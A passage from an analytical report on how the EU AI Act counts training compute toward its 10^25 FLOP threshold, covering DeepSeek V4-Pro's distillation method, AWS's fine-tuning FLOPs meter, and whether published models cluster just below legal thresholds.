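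The Commission may have asked DeepSeek about this. Its August requests also went to unnamed Chinese companies, according to the Arabic news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (عرب 48, 2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the companies questioned about missing data summaries had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. DeepSeek would fit that description if it also stayed out of the talks, but *cash* does not name it as a recipient of the requests.

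In December 2025, Italy's competition authority closed an investigation into whether DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its models can produce false information. DeepSeek promised permanent warnings in Italian and work to reduce such errors, according to Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The case shows that DeepSeek will change its product for a European regulator that has opened a formal investigation. But adding a warning is much easier than redesigning a training run, and the Commission had no enforcement powers over general-purpose models when V4-Pro came out.

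### The next model

DeepSeek stopped offering V4-Pro through its own service within five months. From 14 September, it redirected requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash, which it claims performs better, until V4.1-Pro was ready (DeepSeek, 2026). DeepSeek had trained V4.1-Flash with less than half of V4-Pro's pre-training compute. Its methods had improved so quickly that it could have stayed well below the threshold without falling behind its previous flagship.

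DeepSeek seems to be moving toward larger models. It said it had designed the new architecture for "scaling to larger models". According to 凤凰网, The Information reported that DeepSeek was training a model with 2 trillion parameters, planned one with 8 trillion, and wanted to use Huawei chips for future training. 凤凰网 guesses that the 2-trillion-parameter model is V4.1-Pro.

If the 2-trillion-parameter model activates the same share of its parameters as V4.1-Flash, it will use about 58 billion per token. Training it on the same 45 trillion tokens would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold even by the simplest count. To keep the model below the threshold, DeepSeek would have to stop training before 29 trillion tokens, although it has already used 45 trillion for a smaller model. Stopping that early would be much better evidence of a cap than V4-Pro's pre-training compute being about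 3 per cent below the threshold.

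## What counts as one model when training is divided

DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models while developing V4-Pro, and the training compute legally attributed to V4-Pro depends partly on whether theirs is included. The same question arises whenever a developer divides training among stages, models or companies. If each part counted separately, any developer could stay below the 10^25 FLOP threshold by splitting up the training.

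Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the compute from most parts of a model's training is counted together. The large exception is distillation, because a developer need not count the compute that trained the teacher model. DeepSeek's method falls within this exception, but DeepSeek had engineering reasons for choosing it and also used it for a model far below the threshold. The clearest sign that anyone is watching a compute limit comes from smaller-scale training. Amazon gives its cloud customers a tool that measures their fine-tuning against the EU's rules and suggests that they train less to stay under the limit.

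### What the Commission adds together

The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. A model begins with its large pre-training run, and any later development by the provider, or by others on its behalf, is part of the same model, so renaming an update doesn't start a new count. As under California's SB 53, updates can take a model past the threshold long after its release, so the Commission expects a provider that starts below the threshold to keep tracking the model's total compute.

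Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) finds that a provider's changes to its own model could have created a new model under the draft guidelines, whereas only another company's changes can do so under the final version.

This definition of a model also affects the two-year grace period, which the Commission extends to an older model's whole lifecycle. A provider keeps the extra time if it continues building on an old pre-training run, but loses it if it starts a new one. The deadline for Mistral's Medium 3.5 would therefore depend on whether Mistral built it from the same run as Medium 3.0. In principle, the rule gives developers a reason to reuse old base models, but a company that did so just to postpone its duties would soon have an outdated product.

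The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for use in training, counts unless the data is publicly accessible. The provider must include the compute for samples it discards. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100. Generating the rejected text can take more compute than the training itself. If a model with 49 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, the writing takes about 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP, while training a model of the same size on the best trillion takes 2.9 × 10^23.

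In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft objected to counting synthetic data on the grounds that developers can't isolate the compute used to generate the portion of a dataset that ends up in the final training mix. The Commission counted the discarded portion too, which made much of that sorting unnecessary, but a developer that generates one dataset for several models would still have to divide the compute among them.

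If a provider averages the weights of several models, or starts from existing weights, it must count the compute used to produce those weights. It can leave out safety tests, calculations that its chips repeat to save memory, failed experiments that only taught its researchers something, and the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

The guidelines confirm that all operations count equally, whatever the number format. But the Commission accepts any estimate that the provider honestly believes to be accurate to within 30 per cent.

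The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Erben and colleagues had recommended a similar structure, which counts compute by default and lists the exceptions. Scholars have warned in general terms that definitions like these leave gaps.

### A teacher's training and a teacher's outputs

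Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. It makes five copies and trains each further in one field, such as mathematics or programming, using 4 × 10^23 FLOP per copy. Finally, it distils the five specialised copies into a fresh copy of the base model, using 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Stage | Compute performed | Compute counted for the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the base | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
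| Training five specialists | 2.0 × 10^24 | 0 |
| Distilling them into the final model | 0.5 × 10^24 | 0.5 × 10^24 |
| Total | 1.15 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^24 |

The European Commission would use the total of 9.5 × 10^24, which is below the Act's threshold for presuming that the final model poses systemic risk. The base model's training counts because the final model starts from its weights. The specialists' training doesn't count because the Commission excludes compute used to train "parent" models in distillation, "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Without that last clause, the general rule might count the specialists' training, because all five come from the same pre-training run as the final model and are arguably earlier stages of one model.

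The exclusion covers only the teacher's training. If the specialists write exercises for the final model to learn from, the developer has to count the compute used to write them, because the exercises are private synthetic data. The guidelines don't separately mention a teacher that only assigns probabilities to existing text, as Behemoth did. That computation contributes to the student's capabilities, so it probably counts too, and the example assumes it does.

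If the developer had averaged the specialists' weights instead of distilling them, it would have had to count their training, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Training one copy of the base in all five fields, one after another, would have given the same total. So the same specialist training can put a model above or below the threshold, depending on how the developer combines the results.

The Commission doesn't explain why it is more lenient about distillation. One plausible reason is that a teacher model can be many times larger than its student, as Behemoth was compared with Llama 4 Maverick, so counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would bring even very small models into the systemic-risk class.

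Some lawyers read the guidelines differently. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a provider must count the original model's compute for a distilled or quantised version. This is right for a quantised version, which is a copy of the original with its parameters stored as less precise numbers, so both come from the same pre-training run. But it is hard to reconcile with the official list of exclusions when a student model has its own pre-training run. A cautious provider given this advice might still count its teachers' compute, and in the example above it would then notify the Commission.

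### How DeepSeek trained V4-Pro

V4-Pro's post-training resembles the example but used more specialists. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company made a specialist for each field, including mathematics, coding and following instructions. It trained each one first on good examples from its field and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards suited to that field. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, varying how strongly it penalised long answers.

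It then combined them by on-policy distillation. The student, which presumably starts from the same base model, writes an answer of its own. A specialist in that subject calculates which tokens it would have considered likely at each point, and the training program adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's. DeepSeek minimises

loss = Σ wᵢ × D(student ‖ specialist i)

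where D measures how far the student's probabilities are from those of specialist i, and is zero when they match. The weight wᵢ reflects how important that specialist is. Because the student practises on its own answers, it gets corrections for the mistakes it really makes.

DeepSeek gives engineering reasons for this. A developer could instead merge the specialists' weights or train on every subject in one mixed round of reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek writes that both methods often make the model worse at some tasks. It used the mixed round for V3.2 and replaced it with distillation for V4. To make distillation work with more than ten teachers, it keeps their weights in shared storage and loads them only when needed. It also stores a compact intermediate result for each token instead of a full list of probabilities over more than 100,000 possible tokens.

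The change moved work out of the legal count. Under the guidelines, a mixed round of reinforcement learning on the final model would count in full, whereas the specialists' training does not. But the method looks like DeepSeek's normal way of training, and it would make sense without the AI Act. DeepSeek also used it for V4-Flash, whose pre-training took only a quarter of the threshold compute, so it had no legal reason to save operations on that model. It had adapted the specialist stage from V3.2, which has fewer active parameters than V4-Pro.

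The exclusion probably doesn't keep V4-Pro below the threshold either. Its pre-training alone seems to have passed 10^25 FLOP when attention and the extra prediction module are included, and the distillation stage also counts toward the total.

The Commission's 30 per cent margin may matter more to DeepSeek than the rule on teachers. The simple formula gives an estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 for pre-training, which is acceptable if the true figure lies between 6.8 × 10^24 and 1.26 × 10^25. DeepSeek could therefore have estimated in good faith that V4-Pro was below the threshold, even if a more detailed calculation puts it above. Its case would be weaker if it knew the more accurate figure and reported the lower one.

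These categories are hard to apply to one part of DeepSeek's method. For questions whose answers a program can't check, the model being trained also acts as the reward model, learning to judge answers while it learns to give them. The Commission excludes the training of a reward model, even if it is the same model as the one concerned, but counts any compute that directly updates the model's parameters. Training a single network to do both jobs therefore fits both the exclusion and the inclusion. The conflict has little effect for V4-Pro, since DeepSeek describes this step as part of training the specialists.

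### Companies that modify other developers' models

The rules are looser when a different company continues the training. A business that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it changes the model significantly. The European Commission considers a change significant if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a proportion because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one.

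If the original model is in the systemic-risk class, a company that passes the one-third mark takes on the systemic-risk duties for its own version and must notify the Commission. Otherwise, the company has to document only its changes and the new training data, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ.

A modifier often won't know how much compute the original developer used. If it can't estimate the figure, it must use a fixed limit of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model or a third of 10^23 for any other. This limit can be much stricter when the original developer keeps the figure secret. For a base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier can use up to 3 × 10^24 if it knows the figure, but only 3.3 × 10^22, about a ninetieth as much, if it can't estimate it.

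When the AI Office consulted on the rule in spring 2025, the draft limit for bringing anyone who modified a model into the systemic-risk class was a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The office assumed that no existing modification was that large. Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* reports that the office called the limit "forward-looking".

The arithmetic supports the assumption. To use that much compute on Llama 3.1 405B, a company would have to train it on about 1.4 trillion more tokens. The final rule sets the limit for this model at a third of its original training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used. At Clark's price, the compute would cost about $13 million. A company with that much data and money would usually have a reason to train its own model. Larger budgets for reinforcement learning could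 change this, and the Commission wrote in the final guidelines that the number of such modifiers may grow.

The one-third rule leaves some room to split training between companies. If one company trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a partner adds 5 × 10^24, the partner has used more than a third of the original compute and becomes a provider. It presumably also has to count the compute used to train the base model, for a total of 1.3 × 10^25. If the partner adds only 2.5 × 10^24, it stays under a third. The combined total is then 1.05 × 10^25, but apparently neither company has a model that the Act presumes to pose systemic risk.

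This would work only if the partner were independent, because work done on the original provider's behalf counts towards the provider's own total. Even then, the Commission could designate the model. The gain is also small, since two companies could reach at most 1.33 × 10^25 this way. By the formula used earlier for the American companies, a developer that wanted a run of that size would lose only about $0.5 million by stopping at the threshold. Finding a partner and handing over the model would easily cost more. There seems to be no public example of companies dividing a model this way to avoid the Act.

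### Amazon's compute meter

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has built a tool based on the one-third rule. *Navigating EU AI Act requirements for LLM fine-tuning on Amazon SageMaker AI*, a May 2026 AWS post, introduces the Fine-Tuning FLOPs Meter, which is free for customers who fine-tune models on AWS machines. They turn it on with one line in a settings file.

Before a job, the customer can run a separate program that estimates the compute and shows how close the job would come to the limit. AWS recommends doing this before every job once a customer's training reaches about 10^21 FLOP, roughly 3 per cent of the default limit. During the job, the meter counts tokens and monitors the chips. Afterwards it saves a record for auditors, with a flag showing whether the job exceeded the limit.

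AWS tells customers who exceed the limit to prepare their documents and consider consulting a lawyer. It also suggests training for fewer rounds, using less data or switching to a training method that uses less compute "to stay below the threshold". AWS is openly advising customers to limit training for a legal reason, even though it earns money when they use more compute.

The meter sets a stricter limit than the law, at 30 per cent of the original compute instead of a third. When a model's compute is unknown, AWS's published code always applies a limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, even if the model belongs to the systemic-risk class, for which the Commission allows a hundred times more. AWS also warns of the "full obligations" of a provider, although for most models the Commission asks a modifier to document only its changes. A customer who relied on the post alone would overestimate the obligations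 that come with crossing the limit, and so have more reason to train less.

Few customers are likely to come near it. AWS says that companies typically fine-tune on millions of tokens. Fully fine-tuning a 3.2-billion-parameter model on a million tokens takes 1.9 × 10^16 FLOP by AWS's formula, though its post gives a figure a thousand times higher, apparently by mistake. To reach even the default limit, a customer would need about 1.7 trillion tokens with that model, or about 79 billion with a 70-billion-parameter model.

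The cheaper method that AWS suggests, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. It saves less compute than one might expect, because every token still has to pass through the whole model in both directions:

compute = (4 × all parameters + 2 × trainable parameters) × tokens

When very few parameters are trainable, LoRA takes about four operations per model parameter for each token, instead of the six needed to train the whole model. Switching to LoRA therefore cuts the operation count by at most a third, while halving the data cuts it by half.

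AWS doesn't report how many customers use the meter or whether any has shortened a job because of it. The meter shows that a large cloud company thinks its customers worry about a compute limit and is willing to help them plan around one. But the default limit is 300 times lower than 10^25, and the customers are adapting existing models, so the post isn't evidence about how OpenAI or DeepSeek plans a pre-training run.

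### Safety changes just below the threshold

Microsoft warned that developers might skip small safety modifications under the draft rule, which would have added a modifier's compute to the base model's. It also pointed out that even a small company could become responsible for a systemic-risk model after a trivial change. The one-third rule now protects such a company. A provider that modifies its own model must still add the compute to its total, so providers still have an incentive to skip small safety modifications.

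The incentive is very weak for small changes. Fine-tuning a model of V4-Pro's size on a billion tokens of safety examples would take about 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.003 per cent of the threshold. By the simple formula, V4-Pro's pre-training left room for about a thousand such modifications. Providers also have to report their estimates to only two significant figures, and few could know their total precisely enough to tell that one more safety update would take them over the threshold. The warning is more reasonable for a long programme of reinforcement learning against misuse, which could use far more compute.

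There seems to be no publicly known case of a developer skipping a safety modification for this reason. Such an omission would be hard to detect from outside, because the developer would be unlikely to announce it.

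## Whether models cluster just below the thresholds

The published figures don't clearly show models clustering just below 10^25 FLOP, as they would if many developers were capping their training runs to stay under that threshold. But the figures are so few and so rough that several developers could have capped a run without it showing in the data.

### How many models are above the thresholds

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's data to count about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. The number above 10^25 had grown from four at the end of 2023 to 24 a year later. Epoch AI's own list now has 33 models above 10^25, three of them video generators. But its newest entries date from mid-2025, and it omits even xAI's Grok 4 from that July, so it is of little use for measuring growth since then. Epoch believes another 22 models are below the threshold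 but can't confidently rule them out. The true number when Epoch compiled the list could therefore have been as high as 55, or below 33 if some of its estimates are too high.

Kumar and Manning also forecast how the counts would grow. They first projected that the world's total compute for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of a forecast based on chip supply and use (3.4-fold, with three-quarters of the weight) and the past growth of training compute in Epoch's data (6.3-fold). They assumed that training released models would take 40 per cent of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

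They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 90 per cent of the compute, and models in the next tenfold band down used 8.6 per cent. A program drew models at random from each band until it had used up the band's compute, and counted how many were above each threshold. It did this 1,000 times, varying the growth rate and the share of compute that went to the largest model.

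| End of year | Models above 10^25: median (90% interval) | Models above 10^26: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, all the actual counts fell within its 90 per cent intervals. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts instead from investment in the largest training run, but reaches a similar result of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. Its conservative scenario gives about 10 and its aggressive scenario about 80. Both forecasts use Epoch's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent.

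The forecasts also provide a rough test of whether developers are keeping models below the threshold. Kumar and Manning fitted their forecast to models released by the end of 2023, almost all of them before EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold. Their forecast therefore describes what would happen if developers ignored the law, and the real count should fall short of it if many developers were capping their training compute. Epoch's 33 models from mid-2025 or earlier were already within the range forecast for the end of that year, so there was no obvious shortfall. But that range was 32 to 64, so developers could easily have capped ten models without pushing the count below it.

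### How a bunching test works

Economists use bunching tests to find taxpayers who keep their income just below the point where they would owe more tax. An analyst could apply the same test to AI by counting the models in two bands of training compute, one just below a threshold and one just above it, with equal widths on a logarithmic scale. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, if each band covered a factor of two, the lower one would run from 5 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP and the upper one from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25.

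Finding more models just below a threshold than just above it would not be enough to show capping, because very large models are rarer anyway. By the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's data contained 35 models between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, 15 between 10^24 and 10^25, and four above 10^25. The count falls by more than half at 10^24, which has no legal meaning in any of these laws. An analyst would therefore have to repeat the test at figures that are not legal thresholds, and for the years before the law. Capping would be a good explanation only if the drop at 10^25 appeared after developers knew about the threshold and was steeper than the drops elsewhere.

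Comparing models from the same year also helps, because the largest models keep growing. Kumar and Manning counted five new models in 2023 within a factor of about three of the largest model's training compute, another six within a factor of ten, and six more within a factor of about thirty. Models near the top were spread fairly evenly that year, so a sharp drop at a threshold should be noticeable if there are enough models.

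Nobody appears to have published a test of whether training compute bunches just below the thresholds. Such a test could use Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), which offers its whole dataset as a free download, updated daily. But Epoch AI uses benchmark scores to look for models above 10^25 FLOP, so a model just above that threshold is more likely to be in the data than one just below, which could hide a real cluster.

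### How much the estimates can hide

Suppose a developer planned a training run of 1.3 × 10^25 operations but stopped at 9 × 10^24 to avoid the EU's duties, reducing the total by a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI considers its "confident" estimates accurate only to within a factor of three in either direction, its "likely" estimates to within a factor of ten, and its "speculative" estimates to within a factor of thirty. Even a confident estimate for this model could therefore fall anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25, a range that includes the total originally planned.

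When a company discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often infers training compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by as much as five. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3 70B, when the true figure was 6.3 × 10^24. These estimates wrongly placed both models above the EU threshold.

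Inferring compute from benchmarks can also give estimates that are too low. It puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold and about a fifth of the 3 × 10^26 calculated from OpenAI's hardware. The hardware figure deserves more weight, because the benchmark method underestimates the compute of any model that performed poorly for its size, as GPT-4.5 reportedly did.

Sometimes a single judgement decides which side of the threshold a model is on. Inflection, an American start-up, said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch instead lists Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, because it outperformed Inflection-2, for which the company had reported that amount.

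Errors of this size would make a cluster almost impossible to detect. Suppose ten developers all stopped at 9 × 10^24, and the errors in Epoch's estimates followed a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with an average factor of 2.2. Four or five of the models would appear to be above the threshold. If all ten developers had trained to 1.3 × 10^25, about six would appear above it. It would take nearly 90 such models to tell the two cases apart reliably, far more than Epoch's whole list contains.

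Epoch AI's totals cover pre-training and post-training but also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts unless the data is public. For Microsoft's phi-4, which relied unusually heavily on synthetic data, generating it took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. At that ratio, a model that Epoch put at 9 × 10^24 would have a legal total of about 1.1 × 10^25. So models that cluster just below 10^25 in Epoch's data might not be below the legal threshold.

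### Open-weight models with published figures

The parameter formula is usually accurate to within several per cent, so it gives a much more precise test for models whose developers publish the number of active parameters and training tokens. The table includes the open-weight models from Meta, DeepSeek and the Swiss universities whose compute was calculated earlier, and four others for which Epoch AI has comparatively good compute totals. It leaves out Behemoth, which Meta never released, and Mistral's models, because Mistral doesn't publish their token counts.

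| Model | Release | Training compute | Share of EU threshold | Released after EU duties began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | No |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 180% | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 (pre-training, simple formula) | 97% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 79% | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | No |
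| Apertus 70B | 2025 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 4.3 × 10^24 | 43% | Yes |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 41% | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | No |
| Qwen2 (Alibaba) | 2024 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2026 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% | No |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 10% | No |

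Four of these models are within a factor of two below the threshold, and only Nemotron-4 is within a factor of two above it. This is weak evidence of clustering, because if each of the five were equally likely to fall on either side, at least four would fall below the threshold nearly one time in five. Including attention and later training would probably also put DeepSeek V4-Pro above the threshold, leaving three models below and two above.

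The same comparison gives more even results at two figures with no legal meaning. At 5 × 10^24, the lower band has five models, including V4-Flash, which is at its very edge, and the upper band has four. At 2 × 10^25, each band has one. The drop at 10^25 is the steepest of the three, but reclassifying one model would nearly remove it.

A simpler explanation for most of the models just below the threshold is that their developers chose similar model sizes and amounts of training data. Llama 3.1 70B and Apertus have the same training-compute total because both have 70 billion parameters and were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Qwen2.5 is almost the same size, at 72 billion parameters, and its compute total implies about 18 trillion training tokens. Meta had little reason to keep its 70-billion-parameter model below the threshold when it was also releasing the 405B, which used nearly four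 times the threshold amount, and Apertus's developers were short of machine time.

All four models released after the EU's duties began are below the threshold by the simple formula, compared with seven of the nine released earlier. If the proportion had stayed at seven in nine, there would still have been a more than one-in-three chance of all four being below the threshold. Three of the four are also from DeepSeek, whose chip supply seems to have been limited.

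Thirteen models are too few for a proper test of clustering, and they are far from a random sample. DeepSeek trained five of them and Meta four. V4-Pro attracts attention because it is so close to the threshold, and choosing models partly for that reason tends to inflate the number of models near it. The developers of the largest models also disclose the least, so the table probably has too few models above the threshold.

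Epoch's list has better coverage of models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It gives compute estimates for 25 of its 33 models, with nine between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP and ten between 2 and 4 × 10^25. If developers were capping compute to stay below the threshold, there should be a gap just above it, and there isn't one. However, the estimates are rough and could hide a small gap, and all of these models date from before the duties began.

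The estimates for two of the nine, Huawei's Pangu Ultra (1.1 × 10^25) and Zhipu's GLM-4 (1.2 × 10^25), are better because they are based on the models' parameters and training data. Each developer could have stayed below the threshold by cutting its training run by less than a fifth. But both companies are Chinese and may not have planned to offer these models in Europe, so they may have had no reason to.

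### The American threshold and the closed models of 2026

There is no sign of a cluster just below the American threshold of 10^26 either. Epoch AI's list has no models between GPT-4.5, with a doubtful estimate of 6.4 × 10^25, and Claude Opus 4, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26. With so few models near the threshold, a bunching test would not show anything yet.

If the forecasts are right, there should be about 24 to 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026. But there are no outside estimates of training compute for the leading closed models released that year. In September 2026, Epoch AI still described Grok 4, then fourteen months old, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also estimated that training compute was growing roughly fivefold a year, which would have put the largest run above 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Growth may have slowed, but more likely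 companies have disclosed too little for outsiders to estimate the compute used to train their newest models.

The new flagships are probably well above 10^25, so their absence from the data has little effect on a test for clustering just below the EU threshold. The smaller closed models matter more. Epoch thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below 10^25 because of their size, but it has no compute figures for them, so outsiders could not tell if OpenAI had reduced one model's training compute to stay below the threshold.

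### What developers say about their reasons

A credible statement from someone who planned a training run would be stronger evidence than any of these counts. The closest statement from a developer is *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) by Cohere, a Canadian company that trains language models. In it, Cohere warned that the laws could encourage developers to "game compute thresholds rather than meaningfully address risks". This was a prediction about incentives, published a year before the EU's duties began.

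Cohere argues more broadly that compute is a poor guide to capability. One of its examples is Falcon 180B, which performs worse than Llama 3 8B despite having more than twenty times as many parameters. If better data and methods can make up for that much size, a developer that caps its compute loses less capability than scaling laws suggest. But the same improvements give developers a commercial reason to train smaller models, so it would also be harder to tell when a developer had capped compute to stay below a threshold.

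Developers and their employees have mostly given reasons other than the thresholds for their training decisions. Meta, for example, cited its training budget for Llama 3.1 405B. Transformer notes reports from late 2024 that companies were no longer getting enough benefit from larger pre-training runs. OpenAI's warning about relocation over SB 1047 concerned people leaving California, not training runs.

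Amazon's advice to its cloud customers to train less applies only to fine-tuning, where the limit is far below 10^25 FLOP. A developer that had kept a flagship model's training compute below a threshold would have little reason to announce it, since it would be admitting that it had weakened its product to avoid safety duties. The absence of such admissions from company documents is therefore only weak evidence that no developer has done this.

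The European Commission is better placed than outside researchers to find out whether companies limit training compute to stay below the thresholds. The Commission says its AI Office has received information from the developers of the most advanced models since August 2025 and has held technical discussions with them about compliance. The office can now also require them to hand over documents needed to show that they comply, according to Mondaq. Records of planned and final compute could reveal a limit that outside estimates would miss, unless the company had planned around the threshold from the start.

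The Commission has also set up a confidential whistleblower tool for technology workers, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The tool is for reports of illegal conduct, and training a smaller model is legal, so an employee who knew about a capped run might see nothing to report. An employee could report a split run if the company had left out compute that the law requires it to count. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, so evidence of a capped or split run could emerge from a case about something else.
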